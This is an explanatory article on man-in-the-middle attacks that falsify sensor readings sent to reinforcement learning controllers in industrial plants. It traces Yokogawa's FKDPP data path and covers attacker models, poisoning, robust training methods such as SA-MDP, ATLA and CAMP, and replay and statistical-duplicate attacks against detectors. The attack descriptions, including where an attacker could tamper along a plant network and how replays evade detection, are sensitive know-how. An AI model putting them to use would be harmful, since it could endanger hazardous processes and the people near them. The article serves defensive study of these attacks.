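# Reinforcement learning controllers and man-in-the-middle attacks on their sensor readings

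## How a learned controller gets its sensor readings, and where an attacker can stand

A reinforcement learning controller is software that runs a machine or an industrial process using a rule it learned through trial and error. Engineers let the software try actions, usually in a simulator, and score the results. Over many attempts, it settles on the actions that score well. In service, it repeatedly takes readings from the sensors and sends a command to a valve or a pump. The readings are its only information about the plant's condition. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone on the path between the sensors and the controller intercepts the readings and passes on altered ones. The controller may then send commands that suit the reported condition while the real plant heads for an overflow or a burst pipe.

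### The feedback loop

Industrial control runs in a loop. A sensor measures something about the plant, such as the water level in a tank. The sensor channel, which consists of wires, network equipment and software, carries the measurement to a controller. The controller computes a command, and an actuator (such as a pump, valve or heater) carries it out, which changes the plant. The sensor then measures again. A household thermostat works this way, and a refinery has thousands of such loops.

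Most controllers use a fixed formula called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which sets the command from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. A reinforcement learning controller instead uses a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. The observation is the reading the controller receives, and the true state is the actual condition of the plant. Normally the two differ only by a little measurement noise, and engineers can treat them as the same. An attacker on the channel can make them differ by as much as the threat model allows.

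### States, rewards and the Q-function

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In a simple example, a tank loses one percentage point of its level each minute to the customers downstream. A pump adds three points a minute, so the level rises by two with the pump on and falls by one with it off. The controller receives the level once a minute and chooses whether to run the pump. It earns a reward of 1 if the next level is between 40 and 60 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Demand on a real tank varies, so the general definition uses probabilities.

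The controller's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives in a hundred minutes counts about 0.37 times as much as one that arrives now, and a controller that always keeps the tank within its band has a return of 100.

To choose between actions, the controller needs to compare the returns they lead to. The Q-function, Q\*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the standard recursive form, the Bellman equation:

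Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and the maximum over every possible next action a′. At a level of 59 per cent, switching the pump on takes the tank to 61, outside the band. The reward for that minute is 0, but the level can be back at 60 a minute later, so the value is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. Switching the pump off takes the level to 58 and gives a value of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the best policy switches the pump off.

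A controller can learn these Q-values without being given the transition probabilities, using what engineers call a model-free method. In Q-learning, the best-known example, the software starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took slightly towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. During training, it sometimes acts at random to try actions that its current estimates rate poorly. In service, it usually stops doing this and picks the action with the highest Q-value. If there are too many states for a table of Q-values, a neural network estimates them instead.

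This calculation does not check whether s is true. Suppose the real level is 59 per cent and the attacker reports 40. At a reading of 40, turning the pump on is worth 100 and turning it off is worth 99, so the controller turns it on. If the attacker holds the reading at 40, the pump runs continuously and the tank overflows in the 21st minute. More training on accurate readings would not prevent this.

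### From the sensor to the AI station and back

The Japanese manufacturer Yokogawa Electric has published enough about its products to let a reader trace a real data path. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology jointly developed its reinforcement learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The algorithm works alongside CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's distributed control system (DCS), which consists of the networked controllers and operator stations that run a plant.

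In the product brochure, Yokogawa divides that system into stations. A field control station is the controller that runs the process. Operators watch the process and intervene from general-purpose Windows computers, and engineers configure the system from similar machines. A control bus connects the stations over two parallel lines for reliability. A gateway brings in data from other makers' programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and drive valves, pumps and motors. A separate safety control station watches for abnormal conditions.

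The learned policy sits further up. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, an article by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, place it on a dedicated Control AI Station at "Level 2.5/3" of the plant's automation hierarchy, roughly between the operators' consoles and the systems that manage the site as a whole. The station exchanges data with the DCS over OPC (Open Platform Communications), a family of standards that lets industrial software from different makers share readings and commands. Put together, the two documents give this route:

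1. A sensor sends its measurement to a field control station, or to another maker's PLC whose data enter through the gateway.
2. The reading travels over the control bus, and the operators' screens display it.
3. An OPC link carries it to the Control AI Station.
4. The policy computes a command from it.
5. The command returns over OPC to the DCS.
6. The field control station moves the valve.

The attacker's position on this route determines who else receives the false reading. An attacker who alters data on the OPC link changes what the policy receives, but the operators' screens can still show the true level because they draw on the control bus. An attacker between the sensor and the field control station changes the reading for both the policy and the operators. The doubled control bus prevents neither attack because it protects only against a broken line.

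Yokogawa's interview *Mitsuhiro Yamamoto* likewise puts AI applications on a server next to the DCS. In November 2026, however, Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard equipment, on sale from the 19th of that month. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, the reinforcement learning block in this version runs inside the field control station. If that is right, the control loop no longer includes the OPC hop, which gives an attacker one fewer place to attack from but still leaves the wiring and devices below the field control station. The same summary describes a companion function, still on a separate station, that uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate a concentration or product quality that no instrument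 measures. A forged temperature would carry through into that estimate.

Controllers of this type already run in production. After a 35-day trial on a distillation column at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan, the largest published step came in October 2025. Yokogawa (2025) announced then that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This stage uses an amine solution to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw natural gas, then regenerates the solution with steam. Yokogawa trained and checked the agents on a simulator of the plant, then brought them into service in three phases. It connected them to CENTUM VP to keep the plant's existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the interlocks, fixed rules that stop or limit equipment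 whatever the main controller commands, stayed intact.

Yokogawa, the vendor, reports 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, about 5 per cent less electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. It describes these as initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The savings matter less here than the fact that a learned policy acts directly on a hazardous process, using readings that reach it through a network. The announcement does not mention where in that network the Fadhili agents run.

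### The attack as a mathematical model

Three lines describe the attack. At each step t,

- the plant moves: sₜ₊₁ is drawn from P(· | sₜ, aₜ);
- the attacker reports: oₜ = ν(hₜ), where hₜ is everything the attacker has seen up to that moment;
- the policy acts: aₜ = π(oₜ).

The true state s changes according to the physics of the plant and the real action. The policy π receives only the observation o. When there is no attacker, oₜ is sₜ plus noise. An attacker replaces it with the output of a rule ν, which may use the whole history of true readings, false readings and commands, so the attack can follow a script lasting hours.

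Rani and Franceschetti study a two-phase version of the attack. In the first phase, the attacker eavesdrops and builds an estimate P̂ of how the plant moves from state to state. The attacker cannot influence the plant in this phase, so it can learn only from the transitions that happen to occur. In the second phase, the attacker breaks the control loop, feeds the controller invented states that follow P̂, and steers the real plant with its own commands. From then on the controller receives only the invented states, so how the attacker steers the real plant does not affect whether the controller can detect the attack.

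Published models differ in how much they grant the attacker:

- Some attackers can write every sensor. Others control only a few, and the untouched readings may then contradict the forged ones.
- An attacker without memory computes each false reading from the current true state alone. One with memory can record a quiet afternoon and replay it, or shift a reading so gradually that no single step stands out.
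- The attack may run without a break or come and go. Rani and Franceschetti extend their analysis to intermittent attacks, which mix genuine data in with the false.
- Knowledge of the plant ranges from none, which is enough for a replay, to an exact model. Knowledge of the policy is a separate matter: it lets the attacker work out which false reading will produce which command.
- Some attackers alter only what the controller receives. Others also alter what it sends.

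Whether the attacker can also rewrite the controller's commands matters more than it may seem. Suppose the attacker sends false readings that move as the real tank's would, up two points when the pump is on and down one when it is off. If the controller's commands still reach the pump, the true level moves the same way, so the gap between the false and true levels never grows. The attacker has to open the gap some other way: with a jump at the start, with small errors hidden in the measurement noise, or by waiting for swings in demand that the controller can no longer correct. (In an unstable plant, a small gap widens by itself.) An attacker who can also rewrite commands can run the pump until the tank overflows while sending the controller readings that match its original commands. Rani and Franceschetti's attacker can do this. Many models of observation attacks don't allow it, so a result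 about one kind of attacker may reveal little about the other.

### Attacks that resemble this one

In physical spoofing, the attacker manipulates what the sensor measures and does not tamper with the channel. For example, a person who warms a temperature probe with a heat gun puts a false reading into the control system without touching the network. The controller may receive the same false reading as in a man-in-the-middle attack, but the defences differ. A cryptographic signature on the message exposes a forgery made in transit, but it does not help against physical spoofing because the sensor itself signs the false reading.

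An attacker with physical access to the controller's chip can corrupt its computation instead of its sensor readings. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, disturbed the supply voltage and clock signal of a microcontroller while it ran several kinds of Q-learning. The glitches changed the selected action during deployment and corrupted stored values during learning. In a simulated traffic-light controller that kept learning as it ran, one injected infinite value made accumulated waiting time 148 times worse, although it corrupted under 4 per cent of the Q-table. Keeping three copies of the table and taking a majority vote repaired damage to any one copy, but did not protect inputs that all three share. A forged sensor reading is such an input, so all three copies would agree on the wrong action.

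Poisoning happens earlier, while the controller is still learning, and aims to leave it with a bad policy. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, also describe a man in the middle, but one who leaves the reported states alone and alters rewards, actions or both over T training episodes, so that the learner adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing. They assume that rewards must stay between 0 and 1 and that the attacker intervenes only when the learner departs from the target policy. Under those conditions, they proved that for some decision problems and target policies, no attack that alters only rewards succeeds. Altering only actions can also fail, but altering both succeeds for any target policy. Whenever the learner picks some other action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward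 of zero, so that every departure appears worthless. This requires no knowledge of the plant, and against any learner that learns at the best possible rate, the total tampering grows only as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many episodes require about ten times as much tampering. If rewards have no bound, altering them is enough by itself. The theorems apply to a learner that trains on live interaction. They do not cover the workflow that Donepudi and colleagues describe, in which the controller trains against a simulator built from two years of process records and a poisoner would have to reach those records or the simulator.

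### Three ways to meet the threat

The rest of this section assumes that the controller has finished learning, its chip works, its sensors measure correctly, and an attacker on the channel changes the readings. Researchers disagree about how to model this attacker and how to defend against them. Some think engineers should train the controller against the worst changes an attacker could make within a small perturbation budget, the largest alteration allowed at each step, so that its actions stay sound when its readings are somewhat wrong. Others replace the fixed budget with a limit based on what a detector would notice, since a large change that fits the plant's normal behaviour can do more harm than a small one that does not. A third group focuses on defences outside the policy, such as securing the channel and restricting what the controller can do, because no policy can choose well from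 readings that are unrelated to the plant's state.

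## The case for training against the worst small perturbation

Designers can't know in advance how an attacker will falsify the readings, and a defence tuned to one kind of attack may fail against another. Supporters of worst-case training therefore train the controller against the most harmful perturbation within a set budget. If the controller performs well against that perturbation, no other attack within the budget can do more damage. The same is true of sensor faults and measurement noise of that size, so the training can help even in a plant that nobody attacks.

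Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this view its standard mathematical form. They list man-in-the-middle attacks, sensor noise and measurement errors among the settings it covers. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, add a practical reason to concentrate on observations: an attacker can usually tamper with sensor data more easily than with a controller's actions or network parameters.

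The water tank from the previous section shows what this training could achieve. Suppose one controller runs the pump whenever the level reads below 50 per cent, and another waits until it reads 40 or less. With accurate readings, both keep the tank between 40 and 60 per cent and earn the maximum return of 100, so ordinary training does not distinguish between them. Suppose an attacker can then shift each reading by up to 8 points. The first controller still keeps the level within the band, because it runs the pump only while the true level is below 58 and leaves it off only while the true level is at least 42, so the level never reaches 60 or drops below 41. The attacker can defeat the second controller with a shift of one point. When the true level is 40, the attacker reports 41, the pump stays off, and the level falls below the band. Training against the worst shift would favour the first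 controller without reducing the return when readings are accurate.

### The state-adversarial decision problem

Zhang and colleagues add a perturbation set B(s) to the Markov decision process and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). B(s) contains every state the attacker may report when the true state is s. As in the previous section, ν is the attacker's rule, which here turns the true state s into a false state ν(s) that must come from B(s).

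In the experiments on simulated robots, B(s) is a box around the true state. The attacker may shift each number in the observation by at most ε, after rescaling to make the sensors comparable. For the tank with a budget of 8 points, B(50) runs from 42 to 58.

Older models don't describe an attacker who changes only the sensor readings. A robust Markov decision process lets the adversary change the plant's transition probabilities, which suits a robot whose mass or friction differs from the simulator's. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves change the true state. A partially observable Markov decision process models sensor noise with fixed probabilities, which can't represent an attacker who looks for the worst reading to give a particular policy.

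### Finding the worst attacker, and the best policy

If the policy is fixed, the worst attacker is fairly easy to find. From the attacker's side, the policy is just another part of the plant. The attacker's "action" is the false reading it sends, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. Finding the best attack is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process. The controller's value under that attack, Ṽ, satisfies

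Ṽ(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · Ṽ(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over every false state ŝ in B(s). To solve the equation, start with any guess for Ṽ, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess and repeat. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure is a contraction: each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single answer. With γ at 0.99, 459 rounds cut the error to less than a hundredth of its original size.

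Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues show why with an example that has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on leads from S1 to S2, S2 to S3 and S3 back to S1. The controller earns a reward of 1 for leaving S1 and for each step it stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may report any of the three states at any time.

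Without an attacker, the best policy moves on from S1 and stays in S2 and S3, which is worth 100 from every starting state. The attacker can reduce this to zero by reporting S2 when the controller is in S1, so that it stays, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, so that it moves on. The same kind of attack works against any deterministic policy that stays after one reading and moves on after another. Only two of the eight deterministic policies are unaffected, because they take the same action whatever the reading.

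| Policy | Value from S1 under attack | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin toss earns 50 from every state, and the attacker cannot lower that because the reading has no effect on the action. No deterministic policy does at least as well from all three states. In an ordinary Markov decision process, for any random policy there is always a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state.

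The example also has no optimal policy, meaning one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Such a policy would have to match "always stay" by earning 100 from S2 and S3, so it would have to stay whenever it reads S2 or S3. To earn anything from S1, it must sometimes move on, and it can do so only when it reads S1. The attacker can then report S1 while the plant is in S2 or S3 and reduce what the policy earns from those states to below 100. The designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most. The proof covers only policies that act on the current reading, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that policies with memory might avoid the problem.

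### A bound on the loss

Because an optimal policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues ask how much a given policy can lose. Their answer depends on how much its behaviour changes between nearby readings. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If the policy starts the pump with probability 0.50 at one reading and 0.51 at another, the distance is 0.01. Theorem 5 in their paper is

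largest loss ≤ α · max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

where D is the total variation distance and the maximum runs over every true state s and every false state ŝ in B(s).

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy whose action probabilities never differ by more than 0.01 within the budget, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802 and the bound on the loss is about 198. But the return always lies between 0 and 100, so no attack could reduce it by more than 100. The bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005, and limiting the loss to 1 would require a distance of 0.00005. For a controller that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the distance between two readings is either 0 or 1, which gives a bound of 0 or 19,802.

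Shorter horizons give tighter bounds. With γ at 0.9, α falls to 182, and a distance of 0.01 bounds the loss at 1.82 out of a possible 10. But a process that runs for hours needs a long horizon, where the bound from Theorem 5 is too loose to be useful. The theorem still justifies training the controller to reduce the distance, because a smaller distance lowers the bound on the loss.

### The regulariser

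A regulariser is an extra term in the training objective that penalises an unwanted property. Here the property is a policy that changes its action sharply when the reading changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues built versions for three training algorithms. The main one extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method whose policies draw each action from a bell curve. The network sets the centre of the curve, μ(s), and the width does not depend on the state. Training repeats four steps:

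1. Run the current policy and collect the states it visits.
2. For each state s, search B(s) for the false state ŝ that moves the centre of the curve furthest.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two curves, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a single action with standard deviation σ, it is (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/2σ².
4. Add up these divergences, multiply the sum by a weight κ, add the result to the usual PPO loss and update the network.

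A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, because the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. If a false reading moves the average pump speed from 50 to 51 and the standard deviation is 10, the divergence is 0.005 and the distance is at most 0.05.

In the second step, an ordinary gradient search cannot move from ŝ = s, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so its slope is also zero. One remedy is to add random noise to each search step, which is simple but may miss the worst false state. The other is convex relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear unit of the network in simple bounds to compute an upper bound on the true maximum. Training against that upper bound is safer, but takes a few times as much computation as running the network.

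For controllers based on Q-values, the penalty applies when some reading in B(s) would bring another action's Q-value too close to that of the action the policy prefers at s. Convex relaxation can then prove, frame by frame, that no change within the budget alters the chosen action.

Earlier researchers had tried the more obvious method of attacking the controller during training and letting it learn from the falsified data. Zhang and colleagues compared both approaches on simulated walking robots. They ran five attacks on every controller, including two strong ones they had designed, and reported each controller's lowest average score.

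| Training method | Hopper: no attack / worst attack | Walker2d: no attack / worst attack | Humanoid: no attack / worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO with attacks on half the training steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| PPO with regulariser, noisy search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| PPO with regulariser, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

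Controllers trained on attacked data performed very badly even when nobody attacked them. The regulariser worked much better, but the results were uneven. With the noisy search, the worst attack lowered the Humanoid controller's score by 8 per cent and the Hopper controller's by 60 per cent.

In the Atari game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range cut a plain controller's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible. A regularised controller still scored 21, and Zhang and colleagues could prove that no attack within this limit would have changed any of its actions during the test games. They could prove this for 98 per cent of the actions in Bank Heist, but only 48 per cent in Road Runner.

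Certifying actions does not generally certify the return. If two actions are possible at an uncertified step, calculating the worst-case return requires following both, and 20 such steps produce more than a million possible runs. Even in Pong, the proof covers only the starting positions that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Training against a learned adversary

A controller can be robust to small shifts without being smooth. Both tank controllers described above switch the pump abruptly at a threshold, so the regulariser penalises both, although only the one that waits until 40 is vulnerable to a small shift. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of weakness. A neural network may react erratically to tiny changes in its input, and the policy itself may be fragile, even if it uses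 an exact table and no network.

The second weakness appears in a demonstration on a small grid with a goal and several traps. Without an attacker, the best policy reaches the goal easily. An attacker who can only misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring square can make the same policy run into a trap repeatedly. A policy with memory, computed against that attacker, reaches the goal almost as reliably as the best policy does without an attacker.

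Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) applies the earlier result that finding the worst attacker means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. A second neural network acts as the attacker. It receives the true state and outputs a shift, which the software clips to the budget. Its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The software alternates between updating the controller and updating the attacker, keeping the other fixed each time. The attacker network learns from the outcomes of its shifts, so it needs no access to the policy's internals.

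Zhang and colleagues also gave some controllers a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. Against a fixed attacker, the controller must act on unreliable observations, so the best action generally depends on past readings as well as the current one.

Earlier tests had underestimated how much an attack could lower a controller's score. On Walker2d, a regularised controller scored 3,808 under the strongest attack from the 2020 paper and 2,908 under the learned attacker. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the older attack cut a plain controller's score from 5,687 to 268, while the learned attacker cut it to −872 by making the robot run backwards.

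For each method, the group trained 21 controllers, attacked all of them in six ways and reported the one with median robustness:

| Training method | Hopper: no attack / worst attack | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with regulariser | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
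| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combination has the best worst-case score on all four robots, which supports the idea that there are two weaknesses to repair. Memory alone did not help, as a plain LSTM controller's score on Ant still fell to −513.

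Increasing regularisation does not replace training against a learned attacker. When the group raised the regularisation weight κ to its highest setting on Hopper, the score without any attack dropped to 1,436. A controller that barely reacts to its readings is hard to mislead, but it also controls badly. The coin toss in the three-state example is a more extreme case of the same problem.

These results are at least five years old and share a limitation that later work tried to remove. The learned attacker is a neural network, which is not guaranteed to find the worst attack. A score under attack is therefore only the lowest found so far, as the drop from 3,808 to 2,908 illustrates.

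### Certified radii

A certificate covers every attack within a given budget, not just the attacks that were tried. The most scalable technique, policy smoothing, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. If σ is large compared with the attacker's changes, the noise masks them, so the controller's returns with and without an attack cannot differ much.

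To compute the certificate, engineers run the noisy controller many times without an attacker and record how often its return reaches some level C. Call a cautious estimate of that probability p. For any attack with total size at most τ, the probability of reaching C is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Suppose the controller reaches C in 95 per cent of noisy runs and σ is 0.4. Against an attack of size 0.4, the guaranteed probability is 74 per cent. Against one of size 0.8, it is 36 per cent. Adding up such guarantees over many levels C gives a lower bound on the average return. The largest attack for which that bound stays above a chosen value is the certified radius.

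More noise gives a larger radius but makes the controller perform worse. Until recently, engineers trained the controller with the same noise they would use in service. Wang and colleagues instead train for the radius directly, with a method they call certified-radius-maximizing policy (CAMP) training. For a Q-learning controller, an attack matters only if it changes which action has the highest Q-value. They prove that the change an action can withstand at one step grows with the gap between the best and second-best Q-values. If the best action's Q-value lies at 0.8 of the possible range, the second-best lies at 0.6 and σ is 0.4, no change smaller than about 0.12 can reverse their order.

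CAMP therefore rewards wide gaps. Adding that goal to ordinary Q-learning made Q-values too high and destabilised training, so Wang and colleagues use two networks. A reference network learns the task in the usual way, with noisy observations. The primary network, the only one deployed, learns to imitate the reference network's choice of actions and is penalised wherever the gap is too small.

The researchers compared CAMP with ordinary training on noisy observations in six settings. In Cartpole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Highway is a driving simulator, and the other four are Atari games.

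| Task | Certified return with CAMP, compared with ordinary noisy training | Return when trained without noise: CAMP / ordinary | GPU-hours: CAMP / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, one frame | Higher, most clearly for budgets of 0.2 to 0.8 | 200.00 / 199.94 | 0.98 / 0.47 |
| Cartpole, five frames | Up to twice as high | 195.81 / 199.50 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Highway | Much higher at every noise level | Not reported | 13.78 / 7.00 |
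| Pong | Slightly higher, mainly for budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 27.91 / 12.73 |
| Freeway | Slightly higher, mainly for budgets of 0.15 to 0.40 | 4.00 / 4.00 | 29.75 / 14.60 |
| Bank Heist | Slightly higher, mainly for budgets up to 0.30 | Not reported | 20.11 / 19.63 |

The doubling on five-frame Cartpole occurred at σ = 0.4 and budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. In most tasks, CAMP roughly doubled the training time. CAMP currently works only for controllers that choose from a list of separate actions, so an engineer using it for a valve would have to divide the valve's travel into steps.

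The budget τ limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole episode. The attacker can save this budget for the steps that matter most, which makes it more flexible than an attacker with a fixed limit at each step. But shifting every reading by the same amount uses up the budget quickly. A Cartpole episode lasts up to 200 steps, so a budget of 1.0 allows a constant shift of only about 0.07 per step. For a plant controller that takes a reading every minute, the same budget spread evenly over a day's 1,440 readings allows a shift of 0.026 each. In Pong, a budget of 0.25 is enough to change one pixel in one frame by a quarter of its brightness range.

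The certificate also covers only the average return, so it does not guarantee any individual action. Over 10,000 Cartpole games, the smallest gap between the two best Q-values was zero with ordinary training and usually below 0.0001 with CAMP. When the gap is that small, almost any disturbance can change the action. On Cartpole this usually does little harm, because the controller can correct itself at the next step.

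### What current benchmarks measure

Small, bounded changes are still the usual test in 2026. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang) presents a benchmark for controllers that plan ahead using a world model, meaning a learned internal simulation. It tests four controllers from the Dreamer family, all of which work from camera images, on 20 simulated tasks, half of them robotic manipulation and half general motion control. The attacker knows everything about the network and may change each pixel by up to ε.

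The five attacks have different aims. One pushes the action distribution away from its normal form, another makes the choice of action more random, and a third lowers the controller's estimate of how well it is doing. The last two target the internal simulation. One distorts the controller's picture of the current state, and the other makes that picture differ from what the simulation predicted.

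The main score averages performance over a range of budgets, and a score of 1 means full performance at every budget. On the motion-control tasks, the most robust controller, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.82 under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five attacks. Across the 80 pairs of controller and task, lowering the value estimate was the most damaging attack in 32 and randomising the action in 28. Pushing the action distribution away from what it would be without an attack, which is the change the 2020 regulariser penalises, was the most damaging in only 12.

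The timing of the attack also matters, because these controllers have memory. On four of the motion-control tasks, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.58 when the attacker changed every frame, 0.75 when it changed only the first half of the episode and 0.81 when it changed only the second half. False images early in the episode left errors in the controller's internal state that outlasted the attack. When the attacker changed only every fourth frame, the average rose to 0.94, because the accurate frames in between corrected the internal state.

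Zhang and colleagues also tested simple filters on the incoming images, such as JPEG compression. The filters recovered some of the lost performance, but less once the attacker took them into account. The benchmark does not include controllers hardened by a regulariser or a learned adversary, so it measures how fragile standard controllers are but not how much hardening would help. It also omits detectors and the temperature, flow and level readings that most process controllers use.

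### Restrictions on the attacker

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues consider only attackers that have no memory and follow a rule that never changes. They leave attackers with memory or changing rules to future work.

This restriction matters little for the simplest controllers. If the policy has no memory and the budget applies separately at each step, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which remembering the past brings no advantage. The restriction does matter once any part of the defence has memory, such as an LSTM policy, a world model or a detector that compares each reading with earlier ones. Some later training methods link the attacker's changes from one step to the next, and illusory attacks go further by keeping the whole sequence of readings statistically close to normal.

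The other restriction is the attacker's budget. Zhang and colleagues write that if the attacker can change the state without limit, "the problem can become trivial". They therefore allow the attacker to substitute only states near the true one, so that a reading stays meaningful even when it is inaccurate. Their three-state example has no such limit, and the policy that does equally well from every state is the coin toss, which ignores its readings.

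The tank controller that switches at 50 per cent withstands any shift in the reading of up to 8 points. The attack in the previous section held the reading at 40 until the tank overflowed, when the reading was wrong by 60 points. A limit of 8 points may fairly describe a worn sensor, but an attacker who writes the messages on the channel can put any number in them.

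## The case for limiting the attacker by what a detector would notice

An attacker who can put any number in a message still has a reason to avoid suspicion. If the reported level stays at exactly 40 per cent while the pump runs for 20 minutes, an operator may notice, or a simple program may detect the fault by comparing the readings with the two percentage points a minute that the pump should add. Either can stop the pump, which defeats the attack. Researchers who take this view limit the attacker by the risk of detection and set no limit on the size of the false readings.

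One argument for limiting the attacker by what a detector would notice is that a fixed budget rules out large changes that look normal and permits readings that jump about in ways a real tank's could not, which a detector would quickly catch.

### Replayed, duplicated and learned readings

Control engineers often model the attacker this way. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a man in the middle who overrides both the sensor readings and the controller's commands. The controller tests the readings for anomalies and shuts the plant off as soon as it detects an attack. They distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows about the plant:

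- In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back in a loop. This requires no knowledge of how the plant works.
- In a statistical-duplicate attack, the attacker has an exact model of the plant and can invent readings for as long as necessary, with the same statistics as genuine ones.
- A learning-based attack is the two-phase attack from the first section, in which the attacker invents readings from a model learned by eavesdropping.

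A replay is relatively easy to detect when the recorded readings don't fit the controller's current commands, but with some controllers this mismatch never appears. The tank controller that runs the pump below 50 per cent always gives the same command for the same reading. If the attacker replays the readings 49, 51 and 50, the controller switches the pump on, off and off, just as it did during the recording, so the readings still match the commands. Only the jump from the end of the recording back to its start could look wrong, and the attacker can avoid that by choosing a recording that ends where it began. Engineers can make the replay detectable by adding a watermark, a small secret random signal, to the commands, because an old recording can't show the effect of a new signal.

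The statistical-duplicate attack is harder to deal with. An attacker who has an exact model and sees every command is, as Khojasteh and colleagues put it, omniscient and undetectable. Defences therefore depend on hiding something from the attacker, usually the commands.

Khojasteh and colleagues study the learning-based attack on a plant whose state is a single number:

xₖ₊₁ = a·xₖ + uₖ + wₖ

Here x is the state, u is the command, w is a random disturbance with variance σ², and a determines how much of the present state carries over to the next step. The controller knows a exactly. The attacker has only an estimate, â, and sends invented readings v that follow vₖ₊₁ = â·vₖ + uₖ + w̃ₖ, where w̃ is invented noise with the right variance. The controller's detector computes the residual, the difference between each reading and what the true model predicted from the one before:

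vₖ₊₁ − a·vₖ − uₖ = w̃ₖ + (â − a)·vₖ

The detector averages the squares of the residuals and raises an alarm if the result differs from σ² by more than a tolerance δ. Suppose σ² is 1, δ is 0.1, and the squares of the invented readings average 4. If the attacker's estimate is wrong by 0.1, the average rises by about 0.1² × 4 = 0.04, which is too little to raise the alarm. If the estimate is wrong by 0.2, the average rises by about 0.16, which raises the alarm once the test has run long enough for the noise to average out.

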